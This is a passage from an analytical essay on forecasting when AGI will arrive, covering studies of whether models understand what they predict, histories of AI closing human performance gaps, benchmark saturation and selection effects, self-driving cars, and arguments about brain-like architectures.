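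The overall failure rates were 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for writing and 0.40 for editing. Guessing would classify half the examples correctly, so the researchers doubled the classification error rate to make 1 equivalent to guessing. The models actually misclassified about 28% of the examples, and did worse at writing and editing, with 40% wrong.

Mancoridis and colleagues did not give the same tasks to a human control group. They judged the models' errors to be ones that people who understood the concepts would not make, which is convincing for the rhymes but less so for some of the other material. In one task, the models had to spot psychological biases in posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and behavioural scientists decided the correct answers. Many people who can define the sunk cost fallacy would probably disagree with an expert about some of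 those posts. The experiment therefore shows that the models were much better at defining concepts than at using them, but not how far they were behind people.

All seven models date from 2024 or early 2025, so these rates are poor evidence about the leading systems of late 2026. Some newer models can apply what they have learned to a new situation, as GPT-6 Astra did in the later levels of ARC-AGI-3, which combine rules from earlier ones. But models designed AI evaluations that METR's staff considered useless, which suggests that a model's knowledge of a subject can still far exceed its ability to do useful work in it.

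### Predicting orbits without gravity

Physics allows a cleaner test because researchers know exactly what there is to understand. Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which let astronomers predict their positions very accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a force that falls to a quarter of its strength when the distance doubles. His law also applies to problems unrelated to predicting orbits.

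Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a 109-million-parameter transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, on ten million simulated sequences of planetary positions. It predicted positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999 (1 means an exact match). They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet. It did badly even on our own solar system, where its training had included 1% of the true forces.

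To find out what the transformer had learned instead, the researchers had a computer search for the formula that best matched its force predictions. They did this for five samples of simulated solar systems and got five different formulas, none close to Newton's. In one, the force depended on a single mass and not on distance. When they gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search found Newton's law in every sample. The transformer seemed to rely on local rules of thumb that happened to give excellent predictions.

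Kepler would probably have failed this test too, because he had no law of gravitation. He published his first law of planetary motion in 1609, 78 years before Newton's *Principia* appeared in 1687. Someone can therefore be highly intelligent and still fail to find the law. But the experiment does show that a system can predict almost perfectly without having learned the law behind the data.

Seven months later, *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) found that changing the model's design made a large difference. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate symbol, like a word. The model had to learn from scratch that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001, and it learned this only roughly. Without a good map of space, it could hardly calculate distances, let alone forces. Liu and colleagues gave their model continuous coordinates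 and added noise to the positions it saw in training so that it learned to cope with its own small errors.

They also changed how many past positions the model could see. This matters because, over a short time step,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)².

A model given only two positions can predict the next one well only by computing the acceleration, which comes from the force. If it is given a hundred positions, it can instead fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve. Liu and colleagues checked how accurately they could read each quantity from the model's internal activity.

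| Positions the model sees | Force, as in Newton's account (R²) | Shape of the ellipse, as in Kepler's account (R²) | Long-range predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 | Less accurate |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 | More accurate |

The version that encoded the force more precisely made worse predictions, so this is a real example of the problem with LOOK-UP and EQUATION. A benchmark of orbit predictions would rank the Keplerian model first. Liu and colleagues speculate that the Newtonian model would do better in situations unlike its training data. Their measurements show that the model contains information about the force, but not that it would apply Newton's law to a new task, which is what Vafa and colleagues had tested.

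The reply still weakens any claim that transformers cannot represent the law. The original failure came partly from choices about bins and memory, and researchers found better choices within months. But they already knew Newton's law, so they knew that two positions should be enough and what to look for inside the model. Researchers looking for an unknown law, or for whatever is still needed for AGI, don't have that help.

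### Deep Blue and AlphaGo

The orbit experiments show why it matters how a system gets its score. Yudkowsky made the same point about games in his 2017 essay. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 by searching through huge numbers of possible moves and evaluating the positions with hand-made rules. Some people had expected that a machine would first need progress toward general intelligence. Yudkowsky concluded that the victory had taught us more about chess than about AI, because it showed that a machine could play chess superbly with techniques that were of little use elsewhere.

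Yudkowsky interpreted AlphaGo differently. This DeepMind program, which beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, used fairly general learning techniques that its designers had applied to Go. Yudkowsky took its success as a sign that existing techniques would go further toward generality than he had expected, though he did not think AlphaGo's method would itself lead to AGI. He also admitted that nobody knew whether a victory at Go typically comes ten years before AGI, since we have only one history to examine.

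Yudkowsky argues more broadly that early successes make AI look more advanced than it is because of a selection effect. People are bad at judging how much intelligence a task requires, and the first impressive tasks that machines master tend to be those whose difficulty people most overestimated. As in the earlier probability example, a high score is strong evidence that AGI is near only if such scores would be rare were AGI far off. Knowing how a system achieved its score helps a forecaster judge how rare such scores would be. Brute-force search can win at chess even if AGI is a century away, so a win by that method should hardly change the forecast.

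Brooks saw the two programs as alike. In 2017 he wrote that neither knew what a game was, and that a small change in the rules would defeat both. His description was fair, but Yudkowsky's distinction was a better guide to what came next. By the end of 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero had mastered chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi with a single method, while Deep Blue's approach had mainly led to better chess programs. This one example doesn't show that the distinction is a reliable guide to progress in general.

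It is also harder to identify the method now. Deep Blue's engineers wrote its evaluation rules, but a neural network's method is spread across millions or billions of numbers that nobody chose individually. Mitchell describes a network from 2018 that was highly accurate at telling malignant skin lesions from benign ones. It was more likely to call a lesion malignant if there was a ruler in the photo, because doctors had often photographed malignant lesions next to a ruler. The people who trained the network did not notice this at first. Anyone judging progress by its accuracy would have overestimated its medical skill, because that accuracy came partly from detecting rulers.

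### Landing on a branch

In his essay on Robohub, Brooks used the aircraft that lands on a branch as an example of progress that had to wait for researchers to understand the problem. A bird lands by tilting its wings so steeply that air stops flowing smoothly over them. The wings stall, and the bird slows sharply. Pilots normally avoid stalls, so Russ Tedrake and others at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had to work out the mathematics of flight during a stall before they could copy the bird. Brooks expected an AI that understands the world to require much harder innovations.

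Deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, is the obvious counterexample, and Brooks himself described much of its history in 2015. By then its basic learning algorithm, backpropagation, was about thirty years old. It had originally been practical only for networks of two or three layers, but researchers found ways to train deeper ones, using far more computing power and data. Those networks labelled images much better than experts had predicted five years earlier. Many researchers had been sure that backpropagation had no future. Brooks conceded that they were wrong, but added that it would not have been surprising if they had been right.

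This success required new ideas, as Brooks stressed, but not a theory of how people recognise a baby in a photo. Language models show even more clearly how far performance in AI has outpaced explanation. Mitchell notes that their designers found performance generally improved dramatically with larger models and more text. Engineers can use that pattern without knowing why it holds. Huili Chen and colleagues write that AI systems can be opaque even to the scientists and engineers who create them.

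The history of aviation supports Brooks less than it first appears to. Aircraft carried passengers across oceans and bombed cities long before any could perch on a branch like a bird. The missing mathematics delayed that skill, but not the most important uses of aircraft. AI could likewise transform the economy or become dangerous while people still can't explain how it works and it lacks some ability that every child has.

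The orbit experiments partly support both views. With enough data, the model of Vafa and colleagues predicted orbits almost perfectly without any built-in physics. But in Liu and colleagues' tests, enlarging the model's internal representation did little to improve its map of space, while using fewer bins improved it dramatically. Getting the model to represent the force accurately required further ideas from people who understood the problem.

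Much of the disagreement about when AGI will arrive therefore depends on whether the remaining problems are more like predicting orbits or finding the force law. More computing power and data might soon solve problems like predicting orbits, but progress on problems like finding the force law depends on ideas whose arrival is hard to predict. Researchers have no reliable way to tell in advance which kind a problem is, and the experts who dismissed backpropagation misjudged a method they knew well.

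### Measuring understanding for a forecast

Nobody can yet measure either kind of understanding well enough to predict when AGI will arrive. For systems, the most basic difficulty is that different tests give different results. Huili Chen and colleagues describe research on a language model trained on sequences of legal moves in Othello. The researchers recovered the state of the board from the model's internal activity, which looks like good evidence that the model understood the game.

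Vafa and colleagues trained several kinds of model on Othello and reached a less favourable conclusion. They gave the models new tasks that depended on the board, and found that the models did not reliably treat identical boards alike or different boards differently. When they trained a model to reconstruct the board, it often put pieces in the wrong places but still got the set of legal moves right. It had apparently learned enough about the board to predict the next move, but little more. The two findings are compatible, since a model can contain information that it doesn't use in a new task. But a forecaster could reach different conclusions about whether such models understand Othello, depending on which test they relied on.

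Mancoridis and colleagues had a similar problem within a single study. In one test, a model produced an example or a non-example of a concept and later judged which it was. In another, it wrote new questions about a concept, produced right and wrong answers to them, and graded those answers. Both tests measure whether a model agrees with itself, with 0 being perfect and 1 no better than guessing.

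| Model | Inconsistency about its own examples | Inconsistency in grading its own answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.61 | 0.36 |
| o3-mini | 0.03 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.09 | 0.86 |

The two models that did worst on the first test did better than the other two on the second. Across all nine models, the two scores have a correlation of about −0.5. Nine models are too few to show that the true relationship is negative, but two good measures of the same thing should have a strong positive correlation.

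Tests of understanding can still help with shorter-range predictions. Vafa and colleagues found that the Othello models that scored higher on their main test also learned new board-related tasks better. A company could use a test like this to predict where a system will fail when its work changes slightly. Forecasting AGI is harder because it would take results from the same test over many years and some idea of what score AGI requires. Mancoridis and colleagues tested models released within about a year of each other, so their results give no trend to extrapolate.

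Researchers' understanding might be easier to test. Huili Chen and colleagues suggest that their framework also applies to people trying to understand machines. On an ability-based account, someone who understands an AI system can say how it would behave with different input or in different circumstances. So forecasters could ask researchers to predict where a new model will succeed and fail before anyone tests it, and count how often they are right. The evidence so far is discouraging. Experts failed to foresee how well networks would label images, and the designers of ARC-AGI-3 were wrong about how many moves AI would need.

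A poor record of this kind justifies wide uncertainty about when advanced AI will arrive, but not a late estimate. An improving record would be more informative, since it would make researchers' opinions about what is still missing more credible. It still would not show how much time is left, because deep learning advanced for years without a good explanation of why it worked.

Brooks offered a more concrete milestone in 2014. He wanted to see a simulation of a simple worm's brain produce all the worm's behaviours before he would start to believe that anyone could simulate the human cortex within fifty years. This is a good test of how well scientists understand brains, and observers could agree on whether someone had passed it. But it measures progress on only one route to advanced AI, and the companies that built today's language models took a different one.

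## How long past gaps took to close

If the size of a gap were a good guide to how long it will last, wider gaps would have taken longer to close. Machines have now caught up with people at enough tasks to check this, at least roughly.

### From beginner to expert

In 2020 AI Impacts estimated how long machines took to go from the level of a human beginner to that of the best players. It took over 30 years in English draughts and around 50 years in chess. For three other tasks, the project also estimated how long machines took to reach beginner level.

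| Task | First attempt to beginner level | Beginner to expert level |
|---|---|---|
| Go | Under 19 years | Over 30 years |
| StarCraft | About 0 years | About 21 years |
| Image classification | Over 14 years | 3 years |

The early dates are the least certain. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) starts from a program written in 1968 and estimates that programs reached beginner level sometime before 1987. That estimate relies on informed guesses, because early programs tended not to play in human tournaments and so had no ratings. The end date, 2017, is firmer because AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, that year.

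StarCraft is a strategy video game from 1998. Korzekwa (2020) assumes, based on private conversations with people who write StarCraft bots, that a programmer could have written a bot to beat a novice from the start. In 2018 DeepMind's AlphaStar beat a strong professional, who seems to have finished 13th on that year's circuit. How well AlphaStar compares with people depends partly on whether it is allowed to give commands faster than a person can.

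The image task uses ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos, and allows five guesses per photo. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) tested five people without training, and their median score was 81%. The expert standard was 94.9%, the score of the better of two annotators who had practised on a few hundred photos. A neural network passed the untrained group in 2012 with 84.7%, and another passed the expert in 2015 with 95.5%.

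In all five histories, the machine started at a beginner's level and took between 3 and about 50 years to reach an expert's. The times differ partly because the experts do. The expert in the image task had practised on a few hundred photos, while Go experts had trained since childhood, so the machine had a much smaller gap to close in the image task.

Measuring the gap in percentage points works a little better, at least within one benchmark. The best ImageNet entry of 2010 got 71.8% right, and the 2012 network scored about 13 points higher. At that pace, closing the remaining 10 points to the expert's score would have taken about a year and seven months, but it took three years. A forecaster who assumed a steady rate would have underestimated the time by a factor of two, which is a fairly small error for forecasts of AI progress.

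### How wide the human range is

AI took a long time to pass through the range of human ability in board games, which surprised people who had expected it to do so almost at once. The blogger Scott Alexander described the dispute in his 2017 Slate Star Codex post *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*. Yudkowsky had argued that the difference in intelligence between a mouse and a chimpanzee is immense, while that between an ordinary person and Einstein is trivial. In his view, an AI that took ten years to get from mouse to chimpanzee, and ten more to match an ordinary person, might pass Einstein the next day.

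If Yudkowsky is right, a system that matches a typical adult will soon match an expert, so it hardly matters which of the two is the human baseline. Alexander had found this convincing and thought Go confirmed it. In 1997 the best Go program needed a large handicap in its favour to beat an 11-year-old. As late as September 2015 no program had beaten a professional in a fair game, and six months later AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one. But Grace's data showed that Go programs had improved fairly gradually before AlphaGo, and that chess programs had taken about fifty years to get from the level of the worst human players to that of the best.

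Alexander considered several ways to reconcile the two views. Grace herself suggested that harmful mutations make human abilities vary a lot, even though our brains share nearly the same design. Breaking a random part can make a machine much worse, but the size of the drop is little evidence of how hard the machine was to design. Alexander thought this left too much unexplained, since a mouse still seems much further from an ordinary person than an ordinary person is from Einstein.

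Another possibility is that human brains are badly suited to chess. Alexander compares a weak player to a child whose powerful computer can run only the game Minecraft, and who has to build a calculator out of Minecraft blocks. Weak players may use very little of their brain's power when they play, which would leave a wide gap between them and grandmasters. This explanation doesn't work for driving, which uses the eyesight and coordination that brains evolved for. Yet in 2017 Alexander had the impression that self-driving cars had stalled between the worst human drivers and the best.

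Perhaps machines are far better than us at some parts of a task and far worse at others, and their average happens to be within the human range. That fits the uneven abilities of current systems, but Alexander found it odd that the average would fall there so often. He was most drawn to the idea that humans are so far beyond other animals that even the differences among us are large. This seemed to explain all the data, but he found it shocking and offered only weak support for it, such as the wide variation in human brain size.

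A reader's comment on the essay offers an explanation that seems more useful for forecasting. Early chess programs searched through possible moves and replies, and the work multiplied with each further move they looked ahead. Suppose each extra move takes six times the computing power, and computing power doubles every two years. Programs would then look one move further ahead about every five years (2 × log₂ 6 ≈ 5.2), and so would climb slowly and steadily through the human range. AlphaGo avoided this limit because it had learned to ignore most bad moves. On this account, how long a machine takes to cross the human range depends on its method as well as on how much people differ in ability.

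### Four recent benchmarks

Gaps have closed much faster in recent years. The table gives the best AI score when each benchmark came out and a recent leading score.

| Benchmark | First score | Human baseline | Latest score | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 8.3% (January 2025) | About 90%, experts in their own fields | 74.2% (November 2026) | 22 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 6.25% (July 2025) | None | 98% (September 2026) | 14 |
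| ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | 0.5% (March 2026) | 100%, people who finished each level | 81.2% (November 2026) | 8 |
| Remote Labor Index | 2.5% (October 2025) | 100% by definition | 41.3% (November 2026) | 13 |

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions whose answers are easy to check but hard to look up. According to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026), OpenAI's o1 had the best score at launch, and Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached 48.4% by February 2026. The latest figure, from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, is for a model that could use tools, which the models at launch did not have. The human figure, like the expert baseline on GPQA, combines the results of specialists who each answered questions in their own field.

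FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of original mathematics problems, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. Manifold's prediction market *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4* recorded the first score on the day Epoch announced the tier. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports a rise from 19% to 31%, and its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports 38%. OpenAI then reported 98% for GPT-6 Astra.

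Some of that last jump came from repairs to the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that Epoch corrected 12 of the 50 Tier 4 problems and removed 7 more in June 2026. If the old version marked the right answer wrong on all 19, a perfect mathematician would have scored only 62% on it. GPT-5.4's 38% may therefore have been much closer to the highest possible score than it looked.

GPT-5.4 Pro's results on FrontierMath suggest that it had not seen the answers, even though OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has the problems and solutions for part of it. The model solved 55% of the Tier 4 problems that Epoch had kept to itself and 25% of those OpenAI had access to, whereas leaked answers would have led it to do better on the problems OpenAI had.

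Nobody has a human score for Tier 4, but Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a contest Epoch held on other FrontierMath problems. Eight teams of four or five people, a mix of exceptional mathematics students and subject experts, had four and a half hours and internet access to solve 23 problems. The teams averaged 19%, and 35% of the problems were solved by at least one team. OpenAI's o4-mini got 22%, so in 2025 it was 3 points ahead of the average team and 13 points behind all eight combined.

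The time limit probably held the teams back, since they had about twelve minutes per problem. When Epoch adjusted the results to match the difficulty of the full benchmark, the average team's score rose to about 30% and the combined teams' to 52%. But the same adjustment gave o4-mini 37%, though it actually scored 19% on the full benchmark, and Epoch's researcher doubted the method.

Scores rose by about 3 points per month on Humanity's Last Exam, 6.6 on FrontierMath Tier 4, 10 on ARC-AGI-3 and 3 on the Remote Labor Index. ARC-AGI-3 and the Remote Labor Index started with almost the same gap, 99.5 and 97.5 points, but the gap on ARC-AGI-3 narrowed more than three times as fast. The 10-point gap between the 2012 network and the human expert on ImageNet took longer to close than the 81-point gain on ARC-AGI-3 took.

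Four benchmarks are too few to rule out a relationship between the size of a gap and how long it lasts, especially since leading systems started close to zero on all four, leaving no small gaps for comparison. The table does show that a gap of 80 points or more can largely close within two years.

The earlier calculation depended most on the probability that systems do badly when success is near. On both FrontierMath Tier 4 and ARC-AGI-3, the best systems scored under 7% at most fourteen months before a model scored 98% or higher with at least one harness. Low scores shortly before success are evidently common on tests like these, so 60% looks like a more reasonable estimate of that probability than 5%. But AGI would require many such abilities at once, and the last to arrive might improve much more slowly.

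### Paid work on the Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) is the most like an ordinary job of the four benchmarks, and its scores have risen the slowest in points per month, along with those on Humanity's Last Exam. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025, *Remote Labor Index*) recruited 358 freelancers from the online marketplace Upwork, who averaged over 2,300 hours of work there, and bought samples of their past work. They added some projects from elsewhere and discarded unsuitable ones, which left 240. Each project includes the client's brief, the files needed to do the work and a professional's finished product.

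The projects include architecture, product design, animation, game development and data analysis. In one, the client wants an engagement ring redesigned with a different cut of stone, and needs a 3D model and realistic images in two colours of gold. In another, the freelancer has to turn a recorded voiceover into a minute-long animated advertisement for a tree-care company. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few took more than 100 hours or cost more than $10,000.

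An AI agent gets the same brief and files. Three human evaluators compare its work with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, evaluators agree 94.4% of the time.

When the benchmark launched in October 2025, the best agent was Manus, with an automation rate of 2.5%. About 46% of the failures involved poor quality, such as childlike drawings, and about 36% involved incomplete work, such as videos that stopped early. The few successes were mostly in audio editing, image generation, report writing and data retrieval.

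The human score is 100% by definition, because the professional's own work is the standard. A second freelancer given the same brief would surely fall short of the first on some projects, and a client might reject the work. So the real human baseline is probably below 100%, and the gap is probably smaller than the automation rate implies.

In the first few months the record rose by less than two percentage points, to 4.17%. It then reached 15.8% in mid-2026 with Anthropic's Fable 5, and 41.3% in November with Fable 5.2. These scores are not strictly comparable. Agents tested at launch could spend up to $30 on each project. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the mid-2026 tests allowed $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and up to 24 hours on a computer with more than 30 professional programs. In those tests, a second agent also criticised the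 work as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised it.

Better test conditions probably account for part of the rise, but the models also improved a great deal. In the results Anthropic published in November, the previous version of the model, Fable 5.1, scored 17.9%, less than half the latest version's score. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 20.8%.

The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing the human evaluators with an AI judge, after adjusting it to give the right average for older models. The judge passed 17.9% of the work of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while human evaluators passed 6.25%. In an architecture project, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude. An evaluator has to open the 3D model to see this, and AI systems are still weak at operating such software. The AI judge ranked the models in nearly the right order,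 so it can help track which system is ahead, but it would have made the gap to professionals look about 12 percentage points narrower than it was.

Projects that took professionals longer were no harder for the AI agents. Agents could finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but they couldn't transcribe music or test a real-time game, tasks a skilled person does quickly. This is one reason to doubt that METR's time horizons, measured mostly on technical tasks, apply to freelance work in general.

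### How many benchmarks have saturated

A larger sample can show whether these four benchmarks are typical. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 text-based benchmarks for language models, between 1 and 114 months old, and found high or very high saturation in 29. Most of the 60 came from the reports that developers publish with new models and from widely cited papers.

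Their measure of saturation compares the best score, s₁, with the fifth-best, s₅. It first estimates how much of the difference could be chance on a test with n questions,

SE = √((s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) ÷ √n),

and then calculates

saturation index = e^(−((s₁ − s₅) ÷ SE)²).

The index is 1 when the top five models have identical scores and falls toward 0 as their scores spread out. A value of 0.7 or more counts as high. If the best model scores 90% and the fifth-best 88% on a test with 10,000 questions, the standard error is about 4.4 points and the index is 0.82.

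In their formula, Akhtar and colleagues divide by the square root of n, rather than by n as ordinary statistics would, so that a few enormous benchmarks don't dominate the results. Dividing by n would make the index in this example practically zero, because a difference of two points on 10,000 questions is very unlikely to be chance. When the researchers tried dividing by n on their real data, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, though their order changed little. So the count of 29 depends heavily on this choice and is less trustworthy than the ranking of benchmarks.

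Older benchmarks were only somewhat more likely to be saturated. Among benchmarks up to two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, and the trend in the average index was not statistically significant. If gaps closed at a roughly standard rate, almost all of the old benchmarks would be saturated and few of the new ones would be. Some benchmarks seem to saturate within months, while others last for years. Selection may hide part of the trend, because the study could only use benchmarks with up-to-date leaderboards, and people tend to stop updating the leaderboard of a test that every model passes.

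Larger tests were less saturated, though this is partly built into the formula, since more questions make the standard error smaller. Benchmarks assembled by experts were also less saturated than others of a similar age. Keeping the questions private made no clear difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so the study couldn't have detected a modest benefit.

Saturation is also different from reaching the human level. Akhtar and colleagues deliberately left human scores out of their definition. A benchmark on which five models all score 40% would count as saturated on their index even if people score 90%. The researchers call this stagnation when the models may still have room to improve. Their study therefore shows how often a benchmark stops separating the leading models, which is weaker evidence about how often models have closed the gap with people.

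### Self-driving cars

In driving, by contrast, the remaining gap looked small but took many years to close even partly. In 2007 the American defence research agency DARPA held a race in which driverless cars had to cope with traffic on mock city streets. The results were promising enough to start a multibillion-dollar industry. Sixteen years later, cars from Waymo and Cruise had driven millions of miles with nobody behind the wheel, but Second Thoughts' *The AI Progress Paradox* still judged them not ready for general use.

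The essay attributes the delay to problems that emerge only gradually. Engineers can't learn how their car handles rubbish blowing across the road until it can stay in its lane, and it won't meet many fire engines until it has driven a great many miles. People discovered that they could disable the cars by putting a traffic cone on the bonnet. One Cruise car drove into a construction site and got stuck in wet concrete. Estimates of the remaining work grew as the cars improved, because each advance exposed more problems.

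A gap can also look small but be large when failures have to be very rare. Suppose a person makes a serious mistake once every 500,000 miles and a self-driving car makes one every 5,000. Both handle more than 99.9% of miles without a serious mistake, and the gap between them is about 0.02 percentage points, but the car has to become a hundred times more reliable to match the person. If its error rate halves every year, that takes log₂ 100, or about 6.6 years. A car that handled only 98% of miles safely would be far too dangerous to use, even though a score of 98% counts as complete success on most benchmarks.

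By 2025 Waymo was selling rides with no human driver in several American cities, including Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles. Cruise began selling such rides in San Francisco in June 2022 but suspended operations in October 2023, and its owner, General Motors, stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024. Eighteen years after the DARPA race, a machine can do a taxi driver's job within the areas Waymo has chosen to serve, but a person with an ordinary licence can still drive in far more places.

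Nobody measured this gap on a fixed test with a human score, so it is hard to say how small it was. It seemed small because cars did well in ordinary conditions. The same caution seems to apply to the RLI, whose projects are complete jobs with clear briefs. An agent that can do 41% of them may meet new kinds of difficulty when a client changes their mind or a mistake costs someone money.

### Which gaps get into the record

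The tasks in these histories are not a random sample. Another reader of Alexander's essay pointed out that we compare people with computers only where both have a chance. Nobody holds contests between people and machines at compiling spreadsheets, because the machine would win at once, or at charming voters, because in 2017 it would have lost badly. The record therefore leaves out many gaps that closed immediately, which makes the typical gap look slower to close than it was, and many that nobody expected to close soon, which makes it look faster.

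For modern benchmarks, the second problem is probably bigger. Designers want a test that today's systems fail but might pass in a few years. A test that systems already pass is useless, and nobody will bother with one they seem unlikely to pass soon. Humanity's Last Exam accepted only questions that leading models had got wrong. This guaranteed a low first score. It also made some improvement almost certain, because models sometimes miss a question by bad luck and would get it right on another try.

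Benchmark designers also need answers they can check. The RLI leaves out work that involves talking to the client, such as tutoring, and work whose results take months to judge, such as improving a website's position in search results. It covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. If the excluded work is harder for AI, as seems likely for work that depends on long client relationships, the gap in remote work as a whole is wider than the gap the RLI measures and will take longer to close.

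Once a benchmark becomes well known, developers try to raise their scores on it. They report these scores when they launch a model and can train on similar problems, so the gap on the benchmark closes faster than the gap in the ability it is meant to measure. Akhtar and colleagues cite SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, as an example. OpenAI found that scores on it increasingly reflected how much of the relevant code a model had seen in training. Some of the test's checks also rejected correct solutions, which lowered scores.

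Tasks on which AI makes no progress get much less attention. A company has little reason to advertise a score that hasn't moved, and without new scores a benchmark drops out of studies like the one on saturation. A fairer test of whether large gaps last longer would follow every benchmark published in a particular year, including the forgotten ones, until its gap closed or ten years had passed. Medical researchers follow patients this way because a study of only those who recovered would make a disease look milder than it is.

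The gaps that do close are not independent of each other either. In 2023 Second Thoughts noted that the tests language models were passing all consisted of short tasks that a person could start without any background information. Passing many such tests is remarkable, but it doesn't lead us to expect success at a very different kind of task. The RLI is valuable partly because it is so different from an exam, and models' slower progress on it suggests that exam results alone would have given too optimistic a picture.

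Harder tests now replace saturated ones so quickly that some have no human baseline. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (Burnham, 2026) introduced a benchmark of 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all still unsolved in August 2026. The human score is therefore zero, and an AI that solves even one problem is ahead. Forecasters can still use such a test to track whether AI systems are improving, but not to measure how far they trail humans.

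## Whether today's systems are a guide to later designs

Some of the gaps in that record closed only after researchers switched to a different kind of system. If a new architecture (the basic design of an AI system, including how it learns) could overtake language models as quickly as AlphaGo overtook earlier Go programs, the gap between today's systems and people would be a poor guide to when AGI will arrive.

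Some people conclude from this possibility that AGI may come sooner than the weaknesses of today's systems suggest, because a different design could surpass them. Others conclude that it may come later than the strengths of today's systems suggest, because the present design will stall and nobody knows what will replace it. Both groups assume that language models won't become AGI, but they disagree about how soon a replacement will arrive and how fast it will then improve.

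### Climbing a tree to reach the moon

In the 1960s, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the best-known argument that AI progress would stall. AI researchers described each new program as a step toward human intelligence. Dreyfus replied that, by that standard, the first person to climb a tree had made progress toward reaching the moon. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel called this mistake the "first step fallacy", because it assumes that a successful first step will lead to a successful last one.

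The comparison with climbing a tree to reach the moon shows how assuming a steady rate of progress can mislead. The moon is about 384,000 kilometres away, so at a metre a minute, a climber would be projected to arrive in roughly 730 years. The climber makes real, easily measured progress, but reaches the top of the tree after half an hour and can climb no further.

Dreyfus criticized programs that followed explicit rules, but he saw no reason in principle why someone couldn't build an artificial agent with a body, given components sufficiently like a human's. His prediction about rules has held up well, since today's leading systems came from a rival tradition. In a joint essay, he and his brother Stuart describe an early split between researchers who used computers to manipulate symbols, relying on logic, and researchers who used them to model the brain, relying on statistics and learning.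 Language models descend from the second group's neural networks, which were weak for decades. The best systems of the 1960s were therefore a poor guide to AI's prospects, because later progress came from a different design.

Dreyfus was less accurate about particular tasks. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, mocked his suggestion that a digital computer could not be expected to move a mechanical arm fast enough to play ping-pong. By 2024 a robot arm from Google DeepMind was beating beginners. This refuted the claim about digital computers, but because the robot had learned with neural networks, it did not refute the one about hand-written rules.

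The tree comparison doesn't help anyone tell whether a design is a dead end, because a rocket a few metres off the launch pad is also nowhere near the moon. To know that a design will stall, someone has to identify what it can't do and explain why developing it further won't fix that.

### Byrnes on brain-like AI

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, argued in 2025 that a different design could arrive suddenly. As an example, he says AGI should be able to write a business plan, found the company and grow it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue without human help. Groups of people manage this, but he believes language models never will, whatever developers add to them.

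Byrnes takes the human cortex as proof that a better learning method exists. The cortex consists of about 100 million similar units, which he thinks all run more or less the same learning algorithm. The instructions for building it have to fit into a genome of about 25,000 genes, which also specifies everything else in the body. Evolution changed little between chimpanzees and us, yet we went on to invent farming, science and rockets without any further redesign of the brain. He concludes that intelligence has a fairly simple core that language models lack.

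He guesses that a system of the new design with human-level ability could learn from scratch on something like one gaming graphics card, using a thousandth of the computing that went into the language models of 2022. Once the design looked relevant to AGI at all, he thinks it would need zero to 30 person-years of further research to far exceed people, and would get there within about two years.

The reason is that the two designs learn differently. A language model imitates human text, so it becomes useful early, but Byrnes expects it to level off near what people already know. A brain-like system would have to work everything out for itself, as AlphaZero did when it learned chess by playing against itself. It would be unimpressive for a long time, and once it could match people, it would need little further improvement to surpass them. On this view, the gap would be a poor guide to how far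 off advanced AI is, because it would stay large until shortly before it closed.

One reader objected that neuroscience is an old field that still hasn't found the brain's algorithm, so people who doubt language models have no particular reason to expect a replacement within ten years. Another replied that computing has only recently become cheap enough for many groups to run experiments at the brain's scale. Training with roughly as many operations as a brain performs in a lifetime, perhaps 3 × 10²³, cost about $200,000. Even so, that reader thought these reasons alone justified no more than about a 25% chance of a replacement within ten years.

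It also looks doubtful that a single graphics card would be enough. A brain has something like 100 trillion connections. If each one needed a byte of memory, they would fill about 3,000 cards with 32 gigabytes each. Byrnes could answer that a connection in the brain may do much less than a parameter in a neural network, and nobody knows how many connections it takes to match one parameter.

The cortex is strong evidence that a more efficient way of learning is possible, but weak evidence about when anyone will find it. People could see from birds that flight was possible thousands of years before the first powered airplane flew in 1903. Byrnes doesn't claim that the cortex is strong evidence about timing. He gave a range of 5 to 25 years and added that nobody knows.

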